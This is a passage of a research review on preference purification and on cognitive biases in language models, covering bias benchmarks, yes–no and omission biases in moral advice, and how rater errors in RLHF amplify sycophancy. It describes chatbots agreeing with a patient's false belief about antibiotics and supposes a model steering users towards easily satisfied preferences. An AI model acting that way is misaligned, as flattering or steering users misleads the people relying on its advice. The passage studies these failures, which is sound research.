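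The approach is hard to test if researchers can freely adjust the penalty they assign to time and effort spent thinking. With a large enough penalty, almost any hasty choice looks optimal, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner makes every choice look like what the person wanted. The defence is convincing only when someone measures the penalty independently or uses it to predict new behaviour. A good strategy can also give a bad answer in a particular case, so a rater who skims two medical drafts may be using her time sensibly and still prefer the worse one.

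### Whether a bias can carry a value

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gives a different reason for caution about removing biases. He objects to treating all values as entries in a single utility function because, he says, people's values depend on many psychological mechanisms, including reflexes, emotions, social norms, taboos and cognitive biases.

Miller observes that one person may be vegan for ethical reasons and another for health reasons, while a third is allergic to animal proteins. They might order the same lunch, but a cure for the allergy would matter only to the third. People also differ in what they will trade. Most would accept a worse hotel room for a discount, but many would not bargain over wedding vows or religious commandments. An AI system designed on the assumption that people will trade anything if offered enough in return could misclassify such a refusal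 as an error.

The mug experiment has a similar ambiguity. Someone might refuse to sell her wedding ring for ten times what she would pay for an identical one. Her prices show the same pattern as the students' prices for the mugs, only more strongly, but few people would call her attachment to the ring a bias. A system that removed every gap between buying and selling prices would remove the attachment too.

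So the same pattern can reflect a value in one case and perhaps an error in another. The students' gap may still be an error, and it may still be possible to tell some values and biases apart. Miller himself thinks that a powerful enough system could in principle work out the structure of human values from enough data, but he worries about how anyone would check that it had got them right.

### Purification without an inner agent

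Hausman once defended preference purification against Infante and colleagues. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) recounts Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges, which she regrets immediately afterwards. Hausman argued that her general concern, her regret and the known effects of sugar are enough to conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational, without supposing that a rational agent inside her had already weighed everything up.

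Infante and colleagues replied by adding detail to Joe's life. In front of the mirror, Joe looks at his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, he thinks that small pleasures matter too and that there is a place for spontaneity. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Anyone who prefers the judgement Joe makes in front of the mirror is assuming that it is the correct one. If asked which situation shows his true self, Joe might answer differently depending on which one he was in.

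Hausman has since accepted much of this criticism. In his later example, his friend Mary, who is close to being diabetic, eats two portions of chocolate mousse and later regrets it. He compares her with Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. Gertrude's choice was clearly a mistake by her own preferences, because she did not want to poison herself. Mary, however, knew what she was eating, and Hausman thinks that an economist who claims to purify preferences like hers is "inventing a preference ordering where none exists". He still supports placing healthy food at the front of cafeterias, but he justifies it by rules of thumb about what is good for most people, not by anyone's hidden preferences.

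#### Making a person's attitudes consistent

Beck tries to defend purification by using a different definition of rationality. Infante and colleagues look for a mental process that would produce the right preferences, whereas Beck uses structural rationality, which requires only that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however she came to have them. A person's purified preferences are then the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her present ones.

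In the sugar example, the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. To be consistent, she must also intend to choose fruit. If she intends to choose cake, replacing that one intention makes her consistent, and the replacement requires no inner agent.

However, she could also become consistent by giving up her intention to stay healthy. This is also a single change, so closeness may not favour either solution. Beck acknowledges this and suggests breaking the tie with other evidence, such as the common knowledge that health is usually good for people. That evidence may be sound, but it comes from outside the person whose preferences the economist is trying to purify.

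Beck can use such evidence because he treats preferences as a guide to what is good for someone, not as what makes it good. The economist Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that this does not justify purifying preferences, because the inconsistencies economists want to remove cast doubt on how good a guide preferences are.

#### Looking beneath preferences to desires

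In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Thoma (2021) asks whether purified preferences are supposed to be real or hypothetical. If they are real, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible for people who choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox. If they are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Someone who knew everything in every library might not want to read, but that does not make reading worthless to an ignorant person who wants to learn.

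Thoma's solution is to look for values one level below preferences. A cafeteria customer may want her snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap. Her preference for one snack over another is a judgement about which better serves these desires, and it can be mistaken. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might avoid mince pies because she wrongly believes they contain meat.

But the desires often do not determine a full ranking. One snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third healthy and cheap but bland. If the customer's desires are vague, there may be no fact about which snack serves them best. Thoma agrees with Infante and colleagues on this point.

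She therefore defends a cautious method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They first discard choices that clearly rest on a misunderstanding, such as avoiding the mince pies. Among the remaining choices, they rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a customer never takes liquorice when chocolate is available, chocolate ranks higher. If the customer's choice between chocolate and bananas depends on the display, the method leaves them unranked.

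Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, returns to the problem that economic models attribute precise attitudes to people whose real attitudes are often fuzzy. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, is somewhat more optimistic. He argues that when a choice varies with context, the reason it varies determines whether economists may correct it.

#### The objection that remains

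Beck and Thoma both show that purification does not need an inner rational agent, so the criticism that it assumes one applies only to some versions of the project. The objection that correct reasoning may be consistent with several rankings is much harder to answer. Beck resolves such cases with outside evidence, Thoma leaves them unresolved, and Hausman no longer claims that there is a hidden ranking to recover.

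This does not show that people have no values beneath their biases. Joe cares about his health and about small pleasures wherever he is standing, but he has no fixed way of weighing one against the other, and the display at the counter temporarily gives him one. A system could therefore still correct Joe if he thought the cake was sugar-free or paid more than he had to for the same slice, but it could not correct his choice between cake and fruit by appealing to a ranking he does not have.

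### Training a system on unsettled preferences

If the remaining objection is right, the standard kind of reward function cannot represent some judgements. It assigns a number to every answer, so any two answers are either ranked or exactly tied, even when the person has not settled how they compare. An unsettled comparison differs from a tie. If Joe valued cake and fruit equally, a small discount on the fruit would lead him to choose it wherever it was placed, but in fact he would pay extra for whichever is at the front.

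The same problem affects the correction in the surgery case. Once the two drafts score the same, any trivial difference, such as a slightly shorter sentence, will determine which one the reward model ranks higher. If the raters had no settled view about how to word bad news, the corrected score represents them no more accurately than the biased one.

A company could adapt Bernheim and Rangel's method by showing raters the same comparison in several forms and keeping only the verdicts that stay the same. Raters would probably prefer a draft with the correct drug dose to one with a dangerous dose however the company presented them. Their choice between survival and mortality figures might change with the presentation, in which case the company would record no preference. The method would leave gaps in the training data and miss any bias that affects every version of the question equally.

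A chatbot still has to answer where the data have gaps. Infante and colleagues suggest a modest alternative to purification that they call regularisation. If an economist's model requires every worker to have one home, the economist must pick an address for someone who has two, but need not claim that it is the person's real home. Similarly, a developer could fill a gap with a rule, such as always giving both the survival and the mortality figures, and take responsibility for the rule instead of attributing it to the raters.

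Constructed preferences also make it harder to check whether a system has served people well. Hausman describes employees who join a retirement plan if enrolment is automatic and stay out if it is not. Many have no fixed preference beforehand and might be content with either result. A chatbot's wording could likewise lead one group of patients towards surgery and another towards radiation, and leave both satisfied. Their satisfaction would not show which wording was better. If developers trained the chatbot to maximise satisfaction, it could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

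Sugden would judge a change by whether it gives people more options, without searching for hidden preferences. A shopping system built on this principle would offer the buyer a wider range of chocolates and leave the choice to her. But the system could use the principle to compare two menus only when one contains everything on the other, so it would need another way to decide which chocolates to list first.

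## Whether language models inherit human biases

A random number might sway a shopping system's choice of which chocolates to list first, just as it swayed the buyer. Language models learn from text and ratings that contain human errors, but their biases only partly match people's. In experiments, models share some human biases, show others more strongly than people do, and have at least one that people seem to lack.

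### How researchers score a bias

Researchers usually ask a model the same question twice, once plainly (the control) and once with the element that biases people (the treatment). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) introduced 30,000 such tests, which several later researchers have reused. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a marketing manager who must decide what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. In the control, the model only chooses the share, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In the treatment, it must first say whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

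In its simplest form, the score is:

score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / larger of the two answers

The constant k is set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means the model's answer moved in the same direction as people's answers do. If a model chooses 40% in the control and 80% in the treatment, the difference is −40. Dividing by the larger answer, 80, gives −0.5, and multiplying by a k of −1 gives a score of 0.5. For some tests, the formula uses each answer's distance from a reference value instead of the answer itself.

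Scores always fall between −1 and 1, but they are a poor measure of how much a bias matters in practice. The formula divides by the larger answer, so a move from 10% to 20% of the budget also scores 0.5.

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 for 30 biases that researchers often discuss in connection with management, and found every bias in at least some models. Average scores were 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Two biases were strongly reversed in the models. People tend to stick with existing arrangements and hold on to losing investments, whereas the models tended to favour change. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased.

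Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picked its answers at random. Its average score was close to zero because its positive and negative scores cancelled out. The average size of its scores, ignoring direction, was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the language models. An average near zero can therefore mean that a model resists a bias or that its answers are erratic. The smallest model they tested had a low average score, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests.

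### Moral dilemmas

The benchmark shows whether models err in the same direction as people, but not whether they err more. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by giving models and people the same problems. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

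In the first study, four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models gave more altruistic answers to these than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas on topics such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing.

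In the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than humans to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. This is omission bias, although whether it is an error is disputed. The models favoured inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so strict rule-following does not explain the result.

The models also tended to answer "no". This could be mistaken for omission bias, because "no" favours inaction when someone asks "Should I report my employer?" Researchers can separate the two by also asking a question in which "no" favours acting, such as "Should I keep quiet?" Cheung and colleagues found that models leaned towards "no" even when the wording changed and the situation was logically the same, so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice. People's answers also shifted with the wording, but much less, and people did not lean towards "no"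 in general.

The second study repeated the comparison with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third used everyday problems, such as whether to help a roommate, from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases here too, but the participants showed neither, so it is misleading to call the models' omission bias on these problems an amplified human bias.

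Not all models prefer inaction, either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how GPT-4o and o1-mini, a reasoning model, each responded to 1,000 requests for advice about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever in 41.5% of its responses, and o1-mini did so in 99.2%. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man in front of it, GPT-4o advised pushing him in 0% of its responses, and o1-mini did so in 40.1%.

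### The lean towards one answer

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a tendency called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for models. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The models leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement.

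A model that often answers "no" might have a bias toward the word itself, toward the position where it appears, or toward rejecting proposals. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

Huang asked models both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports the action when "yes" is the supportive answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. The bias is then:

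b = p₊ − p₋

A model that always answers "no" has a b of −1, because it never supports the action when asked if it approves and always supports it when asked if it opposes. A model that supports the action 80% of the time under both questions has a b of zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored −0.91 when "yes" appeared before "no". With the order reversed, the score would be −0.49, according to Huang's breakdown. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the bias towards the word "no", and the remaining −0.21 of the first score measures a bias towards whichever option comes last. When Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B, the model showed almost no tendency to reject proposals, so its apparent caution was mostly a bias towards the word "no".

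OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna seemed nearly unbiased on the ordinary test, with a score of −0.08. But when it answered with letters and without extended reasoning, it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, tending to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. A tendency to avoid the word "yes" may have hidden this on the ordinary test. Claude Sonnet 5 also leaned towards affirming. This looks more like human acquiescence than the older models' tendency to answer "no", but Huang did not set out to compare models with people.

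Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements, which did not account for this effect, cannot be upheld.

#### Where the wording matters most

The bias was largest in dilemmas where a model had no clear preference. Huang measured these preferences separately by having each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales. The following formula describes how the ratings and the bias combine:

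p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here θ is how far the ratings favour the action, from −1 to 1, m is the pull towards "yes", and s is how gradually the answers change as θ changes. The function σ turns any number into a probability, using the same curve as the Boltzmann-rational model. If m is 0.3 and s is 0.2, a model with no preference (θ = 0) supports the action 82% of the time when "yes" means support and 18% of the time when "no" does. If the model strongly favours the action (θ = 0.9), both figures are above 95%.

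Similarly, the display at the counter determined which dessert Joe ate only because he had no settled preference. This also means that a model can seem unbiased because the test questions are easy for it. Gemini 3 Flash showed little bias on average, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. Huang's analysis suggests that both the word and the position influenced it, in opposite directions.

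Huang could also recover a fairly stable judgement despite the bias. In one method, models stated their decisions in their own words and another model classified them. These decisions correlated well with the ratings, at 0.87 for the typical model. In another, Huang combined the answers to the two opposite questions, which largely cancelled out the bias towards one answer.

This is a modest success for the subtraction view, but it would be difficult to repeat with people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each time with no record of its earlier answers, but a person who had just approved of an action would probably notice that the next question was the same one reversed. The methods would also miss a bias that affected every version of the question.

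### Where the biases come from

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Neither bias appeared in the base model, which had only been pretrained, or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

Maier concludes that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. Biased comparisons in RLHF may have introduced them. The study involved only one base model, so it cannot show whether the same training would produce the same biases in others.

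Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). In 2024, they and another colleague had found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions often showed stronger biases than their base models. Fine-tuning could have created these biases or brought out existing tendencies.

They tested two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, for two biases. The certainty effect is a tendency to overvalue outcomes that are certain, and belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The table gives the scores before and after each model's original fine-tuning.

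| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models' bias scores were near zero, although T5's small certainty effect was statistically significant. Fine-tuning moved two of the three biases in opposite directions in the two models. But the models differed in their fine-tuning data as well as their pretraining, so either could explain the contrast.

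Itzhak and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each base model on both its own instruction data and the other's. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including all 30 from Malberg and colleagues, and treated each model's scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. The points should cluster by base model if pretraining matters more, and by instruction data if those data matter more.

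They measured this with a silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette is:

(b − a) / larger of a and b

The average over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Only the pretraining result was statistically significant.

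Pretraining predicted a model's biases better than instruction data did, but not by much in absolute terms. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. Chance also had some effect, since the scores for a given bias could change substantially from one random seed to another.

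The result held up in a second comparison, which used versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. This helps to answer the objection that Itzhak and colleagues had used a method of fine-tuning that needs less computation and might alter a model less. It is still unclear which aspect of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in the text they learned from, so the experiment does not show that the human errors in the text caused the biases.

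#### How far the two studies conflict

The findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Cheung and colleagues compared one model before and after fine-tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other. Perhaps fine-tuning is needed to bring out a bias, and pretraining determines its direction. This would fit the table, where every score was further from zero after fine-tuning than before. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, most of the OLMo models kept negative scores for the certainty effect and for belief bias with valid arguments, and most of the T5 models kept positive ones.

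The studies also tested different biases, as the 32 did not include omission bias or a lean towards "no". Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on examples of instructions and good responses, while Maier attributes the biases in Llama to training on what people consider good chatbot behaviour. Training on human approval could well create a bias that training on examples does not. For instance, a company that rewards caution might end up with a model that advises against acting.

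The near-zero scores of base models are also hard to interpret. A base model continues text and may not try to answer the question. If it chooses almost at random, its average bias will be close to zero, as it was for the random program that Malberg and colleagues scored. Fine-tuning might then seem to create a bias when it has only made the model's answers consistent enough for an existing bias to be measured.

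The disagreement matters most for what developers should do. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may need to intervene during pretraining. Maier recommends using methods from cognitive psychology to test models for inconsistent answers, because ratings of chatbot responses are not enough to detect these biases. Giving several base models the same chatbot training and testing them all for omission bias would help settle the disagreement.

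### Centaur and deliberate copying

Most developers want to avoid human biases, but a model that predicts human choices has to reproduce them. If Centaur predicted that people would choose surgery equally often under the survival and mortality wordings, it would be wrong. Psychologists could use a model like this to try out experiments. A defender of the subtraction view could use it as a model of human error, since ordinary language models from 2024 predicted more rational choices than people make.

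Centaur's results in the fourth study partly match what an accurate copy of people would produce. Like people, Centaur did not lean towards "no". However, people in the first study probably had some omission bias, as people often do in moral dilemmas, so an accurate copy should have some too. Dolan reports only that Centaur did not show the chatbot version's strong bias, so it may still have had a weaker one, about as strong as people's.

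Fine-tuning does not automatically produce these two biases. Centaur and the chatbot were both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, but only the chatbot had them, so the content of the training seems to matter.

Even a model that reproduced human judgements perfectly would not separate biases from values. It would predict the buyer's bids of $10 and $20, but its predictions would not show which bid was the mistake.

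### Biases that users bring to a conversation

A model can also encounter human biases while in use. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a biased user makes a model more biased. They gave eight models, mostly from 2024, tests of nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Some tests stood alone, some followed a neutral user message, and others followed a user message expressing one of the nine biases.

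Biased messages made the models' biases larger in six of the eight cases, by between 0.022 and 0.051. Neutral messages had an even larger effect in five of those six models, so most of the increase came from having a conversation at all, rather than from the bias in the messages. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a neutral message raised the average size of the bias by 0.086, and a biased one by 0.051.

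The models did not adopt the particular bias the user expressed either. A user who anchored on a number was no more likely to make a model anchor than to make it show another bias. These figures do not reflect the direction of the bias, so some of the increase could come from less consistent answers rather than more human-like ones.

### Framing in newer models

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested how framing affects 82 models from 11 families. In the hypothetical scenario, everyone alive chooses between options A and B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B survive only if enough other people also choose B. One version of the prompt stated that choosing A guarantees survival. The other stated that everyone survives if more than half choose B, leaving the model to infer that A is safe.

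Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. The change ranged from 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to 100 for Mistral's. However, the study used only one pair of prompts. Gigerenzer's defence of framing also applies, because a reader might reasonably take the second version as a hint that people ought to cooperate. Wang and Zhang compare models only with each other, so their figures do not show whether people would react as strongly.

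*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that the framing effect is now reversed in some models. Kraishan gave seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families 30 tests from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Anchoring averaged 0.163, in the same direction as the human bias. Framing averaged −0.336, which would mean that the wording moved the models' answers the opposite way from people's. Loss aversion averaged −0.586, but scores varied so much across its five tests that the result was not statistically reliable.

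Kraishan suggests that the framing effect may have reversed because training models to give rational answers overcorrected them. But a sign error could also explain the reversal. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and their constant k makes the score positive when the shift is human-like. Kraishan subtracts in the other order but reports using k as the benchmark specifies. Unless k was adjusted, a human-like framing effect would get a negative score.

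The earlier scores fit this explanation, since the models from 2024 scored 0.41 on framing and 0.33 on loss aversion. Such a mistake would not necessarily have reversed the anchoring score, because the original formula can use distances from a reference value. Checking the code could show whether the reversal is real. Until then, the reversal is weak evidence that newer models have the opposite bias from people.

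### Whether more reasoning helps

Many psychologists attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking that slower reasoning can correct. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, so Kraishan tested whether this reduces their biases. These results use only the size of each bias, not its direction, so the possible mistake does not affect them.

Kraishan set reasoning limits ranging from zero to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words). The models often used fewer tokens than allowed. At the highest limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 tokens on average and GPT-5.1 about 118. The limits had little effect on how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used.

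Within the range of reasoning the models used, more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of them. Reasoning models had slightly larger biases than comparable models that did not reason, though the difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance. Asking models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five tests, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Five tests are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

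Huang found that reasoning helped more with the lean towards "yes" or "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 moved about 0.70 closer to zero when the model reasoned. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but the score on the ordinary yes–no test barely changed and would not have shown the improvement. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind Huang measured. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, reasoning nearly eliminated the pull towards the last option but left the pull towards a word in place.

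Some of these differences may depend on the kind of question asked. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed for people. Advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but on questions about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. Instructing a model to be rational reduced its biases.

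This makes sense if belief questions, like the one about Linda, have correct answers that training can reward. Questions about how much risk to take often have no answer everyone would accept, so a developer who wants a model to "correct" its preferences must first choose a standard. A more human-like preference might be an inherited bias or something people value.

### Inherited, amplified, reversed and new biases

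Anchoring is the best candidate for an inherited bias. It appeared in the same direction as in people, both in the models from 2024 and in Kraishan's newer ones. But it could have another cause. A number in a question might make nearby numbers more likely in a model's answer because of how models process text, even if the training text contained no examples of people anchoring. To show that the bias was inherited, researchers would have to train similar models on text with and without such examples. Itzhak and colleagues considered training models from scratch, but it was too expensive.

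Some chatbots seem to have a stronger omission bias than people do, at least in dilemmas where people show the bias too. The evidence that chatbot training causes this comes from a single base model. However, some models readily recommend action, as o1-mini did on the trolley problem. The best evidence for reversed biases is the preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found in models from 2024.

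The bias towards answering "no" appears to be new, because people who answered the same dilemmas did not show it. It also varies widely between models, and some of the latest ones lean towards affirming instead. A hospital that checked its chatbot only for known human biases might compare its answers to the survival and mortality wordings and find no difference. The chatbot could still advise a patient against surgery when asked "Should I have the operation?" and against refusing it when asked "Should I refuse the operation?"

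## How errors in human ratings reach a trained model

Maier suspects that biased ratings gave the chatbot version of Llama its preference for inaction, but his study compared finished models and did not examine the ratings. Other researchers have traced errors through RLHF, from raters' choices to the reward model's scores and then to the chatbot's answers.

### From ratings to scores

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure his cold. One draft answer agrees with him, and the other correctly explains that antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds. Three in four raters choose the first because they like its supportive tone. As in the surgery case, this majority produces a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10 units, under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, but here the higher-scoring answer is wrong. Hiring more raters with the same bias does not correct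 the error. It reduces the 95% margin of error from about 0.45 units with 100 raters to about 0.05 with 10,000, so the company becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

### From scores to answers

Developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this step affects errors in the scores. If training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

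probability before training × exp(r / λ)

Here r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot always gives one of the two drafts, and agreed with the patient 20% of the time before this training. With λ at 1, a score gap of 1.10 triples the odds of agreement, so the chatbot agrees 43% of the time. With λ at 0.25, the same gap multiplies the original odds by 81, and the chatbot agrees 95% of the time, favouring the wrong answer more consistently than the raters did.

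Real chatbots can agree or disagree in many ways, and scores vary among the answers of each kind. Shapira and colleagues proved that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections, where r is an answer's score and a larger λ keeps the chatbot closer to its original behaviour. If training changes the chatbot only slightly, this amounts to comparing the average scores. If training changes it a lot, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average.

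For example, suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, so corrections have the higher average score. With λ at 2, training lowers agreement from 20% to 17%. With λ at 0.5, it raises agreement to 58%, because the chatbot learns to produce the rare agreeing answer that scores 3. A company that checked only the average scores would not expect this increase.

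The chatbot's earlier behaviour also matters, because this kind of training changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. A chatbot that almost never agreed with false beliefs about antibiotics would change very little.

Developers can also use the reward model without further training, by having the chatbot write several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. The size of the gap between scores then no longer matters. If agreeing answers always score even slightly higher than corrections, a chatbot that agrees in 20% of its drafts will show the user an agreeing answer 59% of the time when it writes four drafts and 97% of the time when it writes sixteen.

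Shapira and colleagues found in computational experiments that scores were often higher for agreement, and that these differences changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### Errors that come from working conditions

Raters may make the same error because they do the same job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who rate answers under stress, or spend hours reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately.

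If a fraction f of ratings come from people in a state that raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance of choosing that answer rises by f × δ. For example, if the state affects 20% of ratings and adds 15 percentage points, an even split between two answers becomes 53% to 47%. This gives the comforting answer an advantage of about 0.12 units, which is much less than 1.10, but with λ at 0.25 it would still multiply the odds of that answer by about 1.6.

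Companies may find such a bias hard to detect because quality checks often look for raters who disagree with their colleagues, and here the colleagues would have the same bias. Shared conditions also make ratings less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

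All these numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not measure any effect on ratings of chatbot answers. A company could test the idea by checking whether its raters' preference for comforting answers grows with their exposure to distressing material. Even if it does, the change might not be a bias, since a distressed rater might understand better than a calm one what a distressed user needs.

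### Whether raters have a preference to report

The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that each rater has a preference between the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none. They cite a 1964 study of political surveys, in which many people's answers to the same question varied so much over time that they probably had no opinion to report.

They looked for similar cases in PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers. In 44 cases, the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

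| Type of response | Example | Scores from one rater | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A chatbot returns a greeting | 10, 50, 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A chatbot declines to say whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact: the rater is confused or inattentive | A chatbot repeats the user's question word for word | 47, 1 | 9% |
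| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | A chatbot agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 | 2% |

These percentages cover only the conflicting scores that the researchers selected, so they do not show that most ratings reflect no preference. The sorting also depends on the researchers' assumptions. They classed the scores for the greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no reason for raters to care about it, but a rater who found the chatbot charming at first and tiresome later would have given the same scores.

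Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four tests of whether a rater has a stable preference. A company can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or ask about the same value in another way. A rater who passes may still have misunderstood the task, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting". A rater who always chooses the agreeing draft about antibiotics would also pass.

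#### Judgements of harm

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

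Averaging across raters removed most of this variation in two of the three pairs. Two questions about finding weaknesses in an app had average scores of 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters gave them very different scores. The reactor requests had average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. The wording shifted raters' scores in a common direction there, so adding more raters would not remove the difference. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is typical.

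Ghafouri and colleagues also report that dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results show smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five raters, verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when the panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and for 11 requests when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 requests, or 18.7%.

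The result shows that the choice of raters matters, at least for borderline requests, which made up most of the set. It does not show which verdicts are right, because nobody has an independent measure of harm to check them against. The more consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful, but they may have noticed dangers that the others missed or may have been too cautious.

Consistency is also a doubtful guide to quality here because of how the researchers measured it. They counted raters as inconsistent if their scores for requests on the same theme varied a lot compared with random selections of their scores. But Li and colleagues had deliberately included requests at every level of harm. A careful rater might give 10 to a question about how to support a friend who self-harms and 90 to a request for self-harm methods. By this measure, that rater could look less consistent than someone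 who gave 60 to every request about self-harm.

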